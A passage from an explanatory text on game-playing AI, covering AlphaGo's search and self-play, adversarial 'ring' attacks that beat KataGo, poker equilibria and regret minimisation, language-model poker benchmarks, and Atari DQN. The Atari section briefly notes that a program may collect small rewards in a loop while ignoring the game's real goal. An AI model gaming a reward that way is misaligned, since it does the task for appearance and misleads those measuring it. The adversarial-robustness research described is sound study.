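Here *s* is a position and *a* is a move. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move. *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and *N*(*s*) is the total for all moves from that position. The constant *c* sets the size of the bonus for moves the search has rarely tried.

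Suppose a position has three legal moves and 100 simulations have already passed through it, with *c* = 1:

| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The next simulation tries C, even though C has the worst average, because one poor result is little evidence. If the new estimate is −0.40, C's average falls to −0.25 and its total to less than 0.1, so the next simulation returns to A. If the estimate is +0.50, C's total rises to 0.53 and the search tries it again. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so its estimates take good replies into account.

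When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has simulated most often. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average evaluation, which may come from a few estimates that happened to be too high.

The original AlphaGo also played a quick game, called a rollout, from each new position to the end and averaged the result with the value network's estimate. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games, the policy network alone had a rating of 1,517. Search with the value network raised this to 2,177, search with rollouts to 2,416, and search with both to 2,890.

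### Learning from its own search

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and the rollouts. It started with random play and used a single network to estimate both move probabilities and the value of a position (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

Its training works because search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. In the example above, suppose the search stops after the poor result for C and one more try of A. The counts are now 81, 19 and 2, or 79%, 19% and 2% of the simulations. Training moves the network's probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% towards these figures. It also moves the network's estimate of the winner, *v*, towards the actual result, *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Both changes reduce a single error,

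(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

where *p*(*a*) is the network's probability for a move and π(*a*) is the share of simulations that the search gave it. The full formula also includes a small penalty for large network weights. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which in turn provides better targets.

The search gives each move its own training target, so a good move in a lost game still counts as good. This helps with the credit assignment problem that made learning harder for the soccer agents.

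Every game of Go also has a winner. White receives 7.5 extra points for moving second, and the half point rules out ties. When a program plays itself, one side wins even if both play badly. Two beginner soccer teams would mostly draw 0–0 and learn little from the result.

### The matches

| Program | Training | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | Human games, then self-play | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 |
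| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Human games, then self-play | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Human games, then self-play | Top professionals, online | 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days of self-play | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days of self-play | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero | 34 hours of self-play | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60–40 |

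AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in the three-day run and 29 million in the longer one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which played 21 million. AlphaZero could train quickly because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated games in parallel. Separate copies with almost the same settings also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and beat the leading programs, Stockfish at chess and Elmo at shogi.

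Training a strong Go program soon took less computation. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, estimated that the open-source program KataGo reached at least strong professional level after a week of training on several dozen graphics processors.

### Which conditions the method needs

AlphaGo had several advantages that a soccer player lacks, but they matter to different degrees.

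In its match against AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero had two hours per game, plus extra periods of a minute per move, but it needed much less time to play well. During training it ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, so at the same speed one soccer cycle would allow about 400. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play by KataGo at 64 simulations per move.

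Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the version that beat Fan Hui. With search and five seconds per move, the rating was 5,185. Strong play therefore doesn't require long thinking time, although thinking time adds a great deal of strength. Training uses far more computation, but it doesn't have to run in real time. R2D-RL already makes the soccer match wait for the learner.

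AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move. The rules are convenient for this kind of looking ahead, but not necessary. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero learns its own model from real games and searches with that instead, while still reaching superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi.

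The soccer simulator's rules are public, so a search could run the simulator itself, but this would be slow. One cycle typically took 6 milliseconds in R2D-RL, which allows only about 16 simulated cycles in a tenth of a second. A learned model could be faster and skip several cycles at once, as WrightEagle's hand-written planner does, but it would have to predict 21 other players and the simulator's random errors. The MuZero variant in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) predicts a single next state for each action, which suits Go better than soccer.

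This form of search needs a starting position. In Go, the stones on the board provide nearly all the information required, but AlphaGo Zero's network also receives the previous seven positions because the rules forbid some repetitions. A soccer player can search from its world model, which works while the model's errors are small. If the player has lost track of the ball, it may search from a position that differs from the real one.

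Michael and Obst raise a difficulty with applying AlphaGo's original training method to soccer, where a player has to fill in the parts of the field it can't see before it can predict an expert's next action. Hidden cards in poker cause a deeper problem for search, because a move's value can depend on what it reveals to the opponent.

In Go, a player always sees the opponent's last move before replying. Soccer players act at the same time, but a search could often treat them as taking turns without much loss, because each cycle lasts only a tenth of a second. This approximation is worst when two opponents must each guess what the other will do. For example, if a goalkeeper must commit to one side before the shot, a search will always find a goal if it lets the striker move second, and a save if it lets the goalkeeper move second. Neither search gives the right strategy, which may require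 choosing at random.

A single program chooses all of a side's moves in Go, so every later move can follow the same plan. If one controller chose among R2D-RL's 16 basic actions for each of eleven soccer players, it would face 16¹¹, or about 18 trillion, combinations per cycle. A search could sample a few of these, but the competition forbids a central controller.

If each player searches from its own world model, small differences between the models can lead to incompatible plans. HELIOS reduced this problem by having teammates repeat the kicker's search. This method can work without a central controller when the players have similar information, but it does not guarantee that they will follow a single plan.

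### Does the number of positions matter?

Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, far too many to store or visit them all, and AlphaGo Zero's training covered only a tiny fraction of them. Its 29 million training games lasted at most 722 moves each, so they included no more than about 2 × 10^10 positions. Counting the 1,600 simulations for each move raises that limit to about 3 × 10^13. Almost every position in a new game is one that did not come up in training, so AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from applying what it learned from similar positions.

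The number of states in a game is also a poor guide to how quickly a new program will overtake existing ones. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives about 10^47 states for chess and 10^71 for shogi, yet AlphaZero overtook the best shogi program in less than two hours of training and took four hours to overtake the best chess program. The difference partly reflects how strong the older programs were.

The number of possible actions is just as misleading. On a 20-metre pass, changing the angle by a tenth of a degree moves the ball's path by 3.5 centimetres, but the simulator's random error can move a full-power kick by about 70 centimetres, or roughly two degrees to either side. If directions within four degrees of each other count as one, a player has about 90 directions, fewer than the 250 moves in a typical Go position. Different kick powers add more options, but most are variations on a few sensible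 passes and shots.

Small differences can matter in soccer, such as when a shot passes close to a post, and in Go, where moving a stone by one point can decide whether a large group survives. A game's difficulty for a learning program depends on how often similar-looking choices lead to very different results, which the number of choices doesn't measure.

Hubert and colleagues changed MuZero to consider only a sample of the available actions. It still played Go well when the sample was a small fraction of the legal moves, and the method also worked on simulated control tasks with continuous actions. Soccer's continuous commands alone therefore don't prevent search. This removes one of Michael and Obst's reasons for thinking soccer harder than Go, but it doesn't address their points about hidden information and teamwork.

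### Beating KataGo with bad Go

A superhuman Go program can still have weaknesses that a human amateur would not. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. These adversaries could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights.

Each adversary learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A new adversary would lose nearly every game to KataGo at full strength, so training began against early, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved. The R2D-RL learners, by contrast, faced HELIOS-base at full strength from the start.

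The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick and trained another adversary with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human strength. With 10 million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

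Amateurs can easily beat this adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. A single rating can't describe these results, just as it couldn't describe the cycle among RoboCup champions.

The weakness extends beyond one version of KataGo, and people can exploit it without a computer's help. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing unaided, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Others have since used the attack against several other strong programs.

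KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against an updated KataGo that used only 32 simulations per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it started winning again. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions and a more thorough defence, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns improving over nine rounds:

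| KataGo version | Attack | Simulations per move by KataGo | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, trained on rings | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Final adversary from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
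| After nine rounds of defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |

In the attack called "giving away two stones", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's usual neural network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, and ring attacks still beat the program. They suspect self-play causes this weakness. A program that only plays opponents like itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

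Extra training and search make KataGo harder to beat, and attacks on the defended versions win less often at high search levels. But the defences mostly protected against attacks KataGo had already seen, not against small variations that a human would recognise as the same trick. KataGo remained vulnerable even with perfect information, exact rules and plenty of time. A high Go rating measures how a program does against opponents who are trying to play well, and is a much weaker guide to its worst losses.

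### Language models at Go

A general language model can learn the rules of Go without becoming a strong player. *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) describes Mastermind, a language model with extra training on games. Given a position and a move, Mastermind predicted the next board almost perfectly, including any captures. The researchers also tested how well it estimated the score and each side's chance of winning, and how closely its explanations matched reference texts.

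The Mastermind paper used these tests instead of full games because teaching a language model Go from examples took a lot of resources. The results show that Mastermind learned how the board changes, but not whether it could beat even a weak amateur. AlphaZero is given this knowledge as part of the rules, so it spends all its training on learning which moves are good.

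## Poker: strategy under hidden cards

AlphaGo's value network estimates who is winning from the stones on the board. A poker program needs more than the cards and bets it can see to make this estimate, because the value of a poker position also depends on which hands each player might hold and how they would have played each hand.

Most poker research uses Texas Hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear on the table in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet) or raise. If at least two players are left at the end, the best five-card hand wins. In the *no-limit* version, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. A *heads-up* game has only two players.

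### Why bluffing pays

Suppose two players are competing for a pot of 100 chips, and all the shared cards are out. The first player can bet 100 chips or check, and checking ends the betting. This player is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or one that will lose if the players show their cards. The second player knows these odds but not which hand the first player has.

If the second player folds, it gains nothing. If it calls, it wins 200 chips from a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and loses 100 to an unbeatable hand. When a share *b* of the bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

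200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 300*b* − 100.

The caller's expected gain from calling is zero when *b*, the fraction of bets that are bluffs, is 1/3. If the bettor bluffs less often than that, the caller should always fold, which makes bluffing more attractive. If the bettor bluffs more often, the caller should always call, which makes bluffing a mistake. A bluffing rate of exactly one third is the only one that gives neither player a reason to change.

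The caller's rate follows in the same way. A bluff wins the 100 chips in the pot if the caller folds and loses the 100-chip bet otherwise. If the caller calls with probability *c*, a bluff earns

100(1 − *c*) − 100*c* = 100 − 200*c*.

Checking with nothing earns zero, so the bettor is indifferent when *c* = 1/2.

To reach the right share of bluffs, the bettor always bets its unbeatable hands and bluffs with half of its empty ones. Its average winnings, in chips per deal, are then the same whatever the caller does:

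| With nothing, the bettor | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 50 | 100 |
| Bluffs half the time | 75 | 75 |
| Always bluffs | 100 | 50 |

Bluffing half the time is the bettor's *equilibrium strategy*. It guarantees an average of 75 chips, and no other strategy guarantees more. Bluffs earn nothing on average against a caller who calls half the time, but they give the caller a reason to call, so the bettor wins more with unbeatable hands.

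The position's value depends on how likely the bettor is to have the unbeatable hand, even when the pot and the visible cards stay the same. If that probability is *p*, the bettor can guarantee an average of 150*p* chips, up to a maximum of 100 when *p* reaches two-thirds. The position is worth 30 chips to the bettor when *p* is 20%, compared with 75 when *p* is 50%.

### Learning from regret

Poker programs find equilibrium strategies with *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). The program plays both sides over many rounds, and treats all situations that look the same to a player as one decision. It works as follows:

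1. In the first round, choose among the available actions with equal probability at every decision.
2. For each decision, work out how much better or worse each action would have done than the current mix. This difference is the action's *regret*.
3. Multiply the regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to this decision if the player itself did everything it could to get there. This is the "counterfactual" part.
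4. Add the result to a running total for that action.
5. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring negative ones. If no total is positive, choose equally again.
6. After many rounds, return the average strategy from all of them.

In a variant of the same final bet, the bettor has an unbeatable hand in only 40% of deals and, for simplicity, always bets it. In round one the bettor also bluffs with half of its empty hands, which adds a bluff in 30% of deals. Calling earns 0.3 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 chips per deal and folding earns zero, so the caller's even mix of the two earns 10. The regret is +10 for calling and −10 for folding, so the caller always calls in round two.

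Bluffing now loses 100 chips every time, while checking loses nothing. The bettor's even mix loses an average of 50, so checking has a regret of 50 × 0.6 = 30 and bluffing has −30. In round three the bettor stops bluffing, which makes constant calling a mistake. By round four, calling and folding have equal totals, and the caller returns to an even mix.

The strategies keep swinging like this, but their averages approach the equilibrium. In this game's equilibrium, the caller calls half the time and the bettor bluffs with a third of its empty hands. The bettor therefore bluffs on 20% of deals and bets a real hand on 40%, so a third of the bets are still bluffs. In any two-player zero-sum game, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, and the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

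In 2015 Bowling, Burch and colleagues used a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimization to solve heads-up *limit* hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. Their strategy was so close to equilibrium that a lifetime of play would not be enough to show it could be beaten. The no-limit game is far larger, with more than 10^164 nodes in its game tree according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026). Early no-limit programs therefore solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. They had trouble when an opponent chose a size that the simplified game left out.

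### Searching over beliefs

A program can avoid some of this simplification by searching during play, as AlphaGo does. A Go search starts from a known position, but poker players can't see each other's cards, so a poker search starts from *beliefs*, a probability for each hand that each player might hold. Before any shared cards are dealt, a player sees only its own two cards, and an opponent could hold any of 1,225 hands.

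After each action by the opponent, the program multiplies the probability of each possible hand by the chance that the opponent would take that action with it, then rescales the results to add up to one. In the first bluffing example, the bettor is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or nothing. The bettor always bets with the unbeatable hand and bets half the time with nothing, so after a bet the probability of the unbeatable hand is two-thirds and the probability of nothing is one-third.

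Correct beliefs about the opponent's cards are not enough to make a search safe. When a third of the bets are bluffs, calling and folding both earn zero, so a search that relies only on these beliefs could fold every time. The bettor could then profit by bluffing with every weak hand.

DeepStack, a program from the University of Alberta, prevents this by also tracking how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. Here the bettor can expect 150 chips with the unbeatable hand and zero with a worthless one. The bettor would exceed the first limit if called more than half the time and the second if called less than half the time. The search has to satisfy both limits, so it finds the correct calling rate of one half.

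DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the rest of the game. The network takes both players' beliefs as input and gives a value for every possible hand, whereas AlphaGo's gives one value for a position. In the bluffing example, DeepStack's network would have to learn the 150*p* formula.

### Matches against professionals

Poker players measure results in big blinds per 100 hands. The *big blind* is a forced bet that sets the stakes. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's usual winnings at about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

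| Program | Opponents | Hands | Program's result per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | Four professionals, heads-up | 80,000 | −9 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals, heads-up | 44,852 | +49 |
| Libratus, 2017 | Four heads-up specialists | 120,000 | +15 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Five professionals at a six-player table | 10,000 | +5 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, 2019 | One professional at a time | 10,000 | +3 |

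The programs can't be ranked by their margins because their opponents differed so much. *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) describes Claudico's four opponents as among the best in the world. DeepStack faced professionals who mostly did not specialise in heads-up play. Only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands asked of them, and DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin. Libratus, which like Claudico was developed at Carnegie Mellon University, played heads-up specialists who shared $200,000 in prize money according to their results, so its smaller margin is at least as impressive as DeepStack's.

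Before the match, Libratus calculated a strategy for a simplified version of the game. During a hand, it solved the later betting rounds in more detail, and overnight it added responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used often. Li and colleagues report that it used more than 15 million processor-core hours in total.

Pluribus needed far less computing power than Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm also built. They reported in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that computing its main strategy took eight days on a single 64-core server. During play, Pluribus searched a few moves ahead, then assumed each player could choose among four ways of continuing, such as folding more or raising more. This kept it from relying on a plan that worked only if its opponents never adjusted.

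Pluribus also lacked the theoretical guarantee that supports heads-up programs. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players alternate seats. With six players it can, because the others' choices may combine to hurt one player even when nobody intends it. The evidence for Pluribus's strength is therefore its results, which are less certain than the heads-up ones. Against five professionals, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5, after an adjustment for luck.

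Six-player poker does not test teamwork either. Every player tries to win chips from all the others, and the rules forbid partnerships. Even when five copies of Pluribus played at the same table, they did not cooperate.

### One algorithm for Go and poker

DeepStack and AlphaGo both combine search with a learned value network, and Student of Games merges their approaches into one algorithm. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2023) tested it on Go, chess, heads-up no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive whose location is usually hidden.

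The search alternates between updating regrets throughout the current tree and adding new positions to it, mainly along promising lines of play. During the updates, a network estimates the values at the tree's leaves. As in AlphaGo Zero, the search results become training targets for the network.

The same code works for Go because Go is a special case in which players have no private information. The network takes as input the probabilities of what each player might privately know, and in Go there is only one possibility, with probability one. The network therefore outputs a single value for the board instead of one for each possible hand.

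Student of Games beat Slumbot, the champion of the last major computer poker competition, by 0.7 ± 0.3 big blinds per 100 hands. At Go it reached at least strong amateur level but lost almost every game to AlphaZero. One method can therefore learn games both with and without hidden information, though it plays Go less well than a program built for perfect information.

### Hidden cards and hidden players

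Student of Games has to list every piece of hidden information consistent with what everyone can see. A poker program can do this because the deck is known and the possible hands are discrete and few. The rules are also exact, so the program can calculate the chance of each future card.

The possible positions of unseen soccer players quickly become too numerous to list. An opponent last seen ten cycles ago could have run about 10 metres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square metres. That area contains about 1,260 half-metre squares, close to the number of possible two-card poker hands. Three such opponents have about 2 billion combinations of positions, before counting their speeds. A soccer program therefore has to approximate, and it must finish each approximation within a tenth of a second. Pluribus averaged about 20 seconds per hand when playing against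 copies of itself, and the game did not change while it calculated.

Poker is harder in another respect, because the opponent controls much of what a player can infer. The soccer simulator rounds distances the same way whether or not this helps the attacker. In poker, a player who has watched an equilibrium opponent make 10,000 bets may know that a third were bluffs, but still can't tell from the next bet whether it is a bluff.

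Soccer players can also hide their intentions, as when a striker chooses which side of the goal to shoot at. But the shot soon reveals the striker's choice, whereas a poker player who makes everyone else fold never has to show their cards. Success at poker is good evidence that a program can handle deliberate concealment.

### Language models against an equilibrium player

General language models are trained on a great deal of writing about poker, but they have no built-in method for calculating equilibrium strategies. Provost and colleagues at the poker training company GTO Wizard tested them against the company's own program, GTO Wizard AI. The program approximates an equilibrium and had beaten Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Each language model played 5,000 heads-up hands without tools. It received the betting history and its own cards as text, and had to return an action with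 a short reason.

Even 5,000 hands leave a lot of luck in the result, so Provost and colleagues used AIVAT, a method by Burch, Schmid and colleagues that makes three adjustments:

- It replaces the result against the one hand that GTO Wizard AI held with an average over every hand it could have held, weighted by how likely it was to play each of them that way.
- When a card appears, AIVAT compares the estimated value of the new position with the average over all the cards that could have come, and removes the difference.
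- When GTO Wizard AI chooses at random between actions, AIVAT makes the same comparison between the chosen action and the average over its possible choices.

For example, if a position is worth 10 chips on average before a card and 40 after it, the 30-chip gain is luck. The corrections average out to zero over many hands, even if the estimated values are poor, so AIVAT doesn't favour either player. Better estimates remove more of the luck. In this benchmark the method cut the standard deviation to about a third, so a test needs only about a tenth as many hands.

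The adjustment can be large. GPT-5.4 finished 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands ahead of GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman program. Averaging over the hands GTO Wizard AI could have held reduces this to +5.5. Subtracting another 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for choices by GTO Wizard AI that happened to favor GPT-5.4 leaves −17.8, so GPT-5.4's strategy was clearly a losing one.

| Player | Actual result per 100 hands | Adjusted for luck | Standard error |
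|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| A program that folds whenever it can't check | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

The top three models are too close to rank. GPT-4 would have done better by folding at every bet, and Grok 4 did only slightly better than that strategy would have. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3 reflects less than three years of progress.

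Some of the remaining losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as if they matched, which makes a flush seem more likely than it is. Before the first shared cards were dealt, it also re-raised only with its best hands, so an observant opponent could have guessed what it held.

GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it would not punish every pattern like this. In the bluffing example, a bettor who never bluffs still averages 75 chips against a caller who calls half the time. A caller who noticed would always fold, reducing that average to 50. The benchmark detects actions that lose against an equilibrium player, but it can miss good actions chosen too often or too rarely. As with KataGo, a player that gets a respectable result against a fixed strong opponent may lose much more heavily to one that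 looks for weaknesses.

### Adding a rulebook

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, found that language models also choose actions that contradict their own reasoning. The paper's remedy, ToolPoker, lets the model query an equilibrium solver for the right action. This improves play, but much of the improvement comes from the solver.

PokerSkill gives the language model expert rules instead. For each decision, ordinary code classifies the hand, the shared cards and the betting so far, then selects the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players. The code also limits how much the model can bet or call with a given hand. With a pair made with the highest shared card, for instance, the model can typically bet in two rounds and call in three. The model chooses among the remaining actions. No solver runs during play, although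 the experts who wrote the advice had studied solvers' strategies.

Li and colleagues tested the system against GTO Wizard AI over at least 5,000 hands per model. The results are in big blinds per 100 hands, adjusted for luck, with standard errors:

| Player | Without PokerSkill | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
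| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Rules with no language model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and the two together did better than either. The improvement for Opus 4.7 could be due to chance, since its result with PokerSkill is so uncertain.

All three models with PokerSkill lost to GTO Wizard AI, but by less than Slumbot had. This doesn't prove that they would beat Slumbot, because the player who does better against a shared opponent can still lose head to head, and GTO Wizard AI may have changed since it played Slumbot in 2022. PokerSkill resembles a RoboCup team in that people supply much of the strategy in advance and the program decides how to apply it.

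### Language models against each other

Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, compares language models by having them play each other. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced a three-day heads-up poker knockout for the top eight models in February 2026. Poker involves so much luck that a short knockout is a weak measure of skill. The full round-robin between ten models reported by Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, is more useful.

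Each pair played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice, and the players swapped cards the second time. Each match lasted 100 hands. Both players saw all the private cards after each hand and kept the match history, so a model could look for patterns in its opponent's play.

GPT-5.2 came first, winning an average of 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and was the only model to win most of its matches against every opponent. OpenAI's o3 followed with 29.7 and Grok 4 with 27.1. GPT-5 mini finished last, losing an average of 94.9, about two-thirds of the losing models' combined net losses.

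Such averages depend heavily on who else is playing. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It finished well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged −15.2, but lost more than Gemini 3 Pro against GTO Wizard AI (60.0 versus 30.1). The two tests used different stack sizes and instructions, and only Game Arena let models study earlier hands, which may explain the reversal. Another possible cause is that Grok 4's style wins a lot from weak players but loses a lot to strong ones.

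*Poker Arena* (2026) compared models with and without a persistent memory of past hands. The memory helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude. The main experiment covered only 1,000 hands in 50 tournaments, so it provides much weaker evidence of playing strength than Game Arena does.

Newer models have moved ahead of GPT-5.2. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, rated 28 models on Game Arena poker data up to 8 October 2026. GPT-6 Astra led with 439 points, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 417 and GPT-5.5 with 412, but their confidence intervals overlap. GPT-5.2 was ninth with 363. A 76-point lead means that GPT-6 Astra should win about 61% of 100-hand matches against it. The data don't include Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which rank near the top across Game Arena's other games.

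These ratings compare language models only with each other. They show that GPT-6 Astra plays better than GPT-5.2, but not whether it would lose to GTO Wizard AI, or by how much.

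## Atari: a single player and a game that waits

In the standard AI version of an Atari game, the game stops while the program chooses an action, so there is no limit on how long it can take. Go and poker also wait for a player to act, though Atari games look very different, with cars, balls and aliens moving many times a second.

Researchers test programs on these games through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that simulates the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced it as a test of general ability, with an interface to hundreds of games. Researchers usually use 57 of them. A program learns each game separately, but its designers are supposed to use the same method and settings for all of them. Game companies made the games for people, so AI researchers couldn't design them to suit their own methods.

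The program receives the screen image and chooses one of 18 actions: the joystick's nine positions, each with or without the fire button. The console draws 60 frames a second. Most programs choose an action on every fourth frame and repeat it in between, so they make 15 decisions per second of game time.

### How a deep Q-network learns

The deep Q-network, or DQN, takes recent screen images as input and outputs a number, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for each action. It estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing well afterwards. A discount factor γ, typically 0.99, makes each reward count slightly less for every decision before it. DQN usually plays the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally plays a random one in case it turns out better.

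After each decision, DQN compares its estimate with the target

*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the reward it just received, *s*′ is the new situation and the maximum is over all actions *a*′. Suppose it estimates that moving right is worth 2.0. It moves right and scores 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has an estimate of 1.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so the old estimate was 0.485 too low. With a step size of 0.1, the new estimate would be 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.485 = 2.0485.

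DQN learns by changing the weights of a neural network, which also shifts its estimates for similar screens. A program that stored its estimates in a table would change only one entry at a time, and there are far too many possible screens to learn each one separately.

Consecutive screens are almost identical, so DQN stores its experience and trains on random samples of it. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance fell severely without this stored experience. A second copy of the network, updated less often, calculates the training targets so that they don't shift every time the main network is updated.

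DQN also converts every reward to −1, 0 or 1, because some games award single points and others thousands. It therefore can't learn that a 1,000-point target is better than a 10-point one. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warn in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that scores can also mislead because a program may collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what people would consider the goal of the game.

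### Scores relative to a person

To compare results across games, researchers use the *human-normalised score*:

100 × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A program's normalised score is 0% if it matches random play and 100% if it matches a professional games tester. If random play earns 200 points, the tester earns 1,200 and the program earns 2,200, the program's normalised score is 200%. In 2015 DeepMind reported that DQN had reached a level comparable to the tester's across 49 games.

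Later programs did far better on average but still failed at some games. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that MuZero beat the tester in 51 of the 57 games and another program, R2D2, in 52. In the rest, they often learned nothing. *Montezuma's Revenge* may require hundreds of actions before the first reward. *Skiing* adds five seconds for each missed gate but gives the reward only at the end of the run, so it is hard to tell which turn was the mistake.

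Agent57 was the first program to beat the human tester in all 57 games. It learns 32 policies, which differ in how much extra reward they get for reaching unfamiliar situations and in how much weight they give to later rewards. A reward 1,000 decisions away, or just over a minute of play, counts for 0.004% of its value when the discount factor γ is 0.99, and for 90% when γ is 0.9999, Agent57's highest setting. Before each episode, a controller chooses one of the policies, favouring those that have recently scored well.

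Beating the tester is a low bar. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) put human world records on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400%, compared with about 200% for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. When the scores were rescaled so that the world record was 100%, Rainbow had a median under 3% and beat the record in only three of 58 games.

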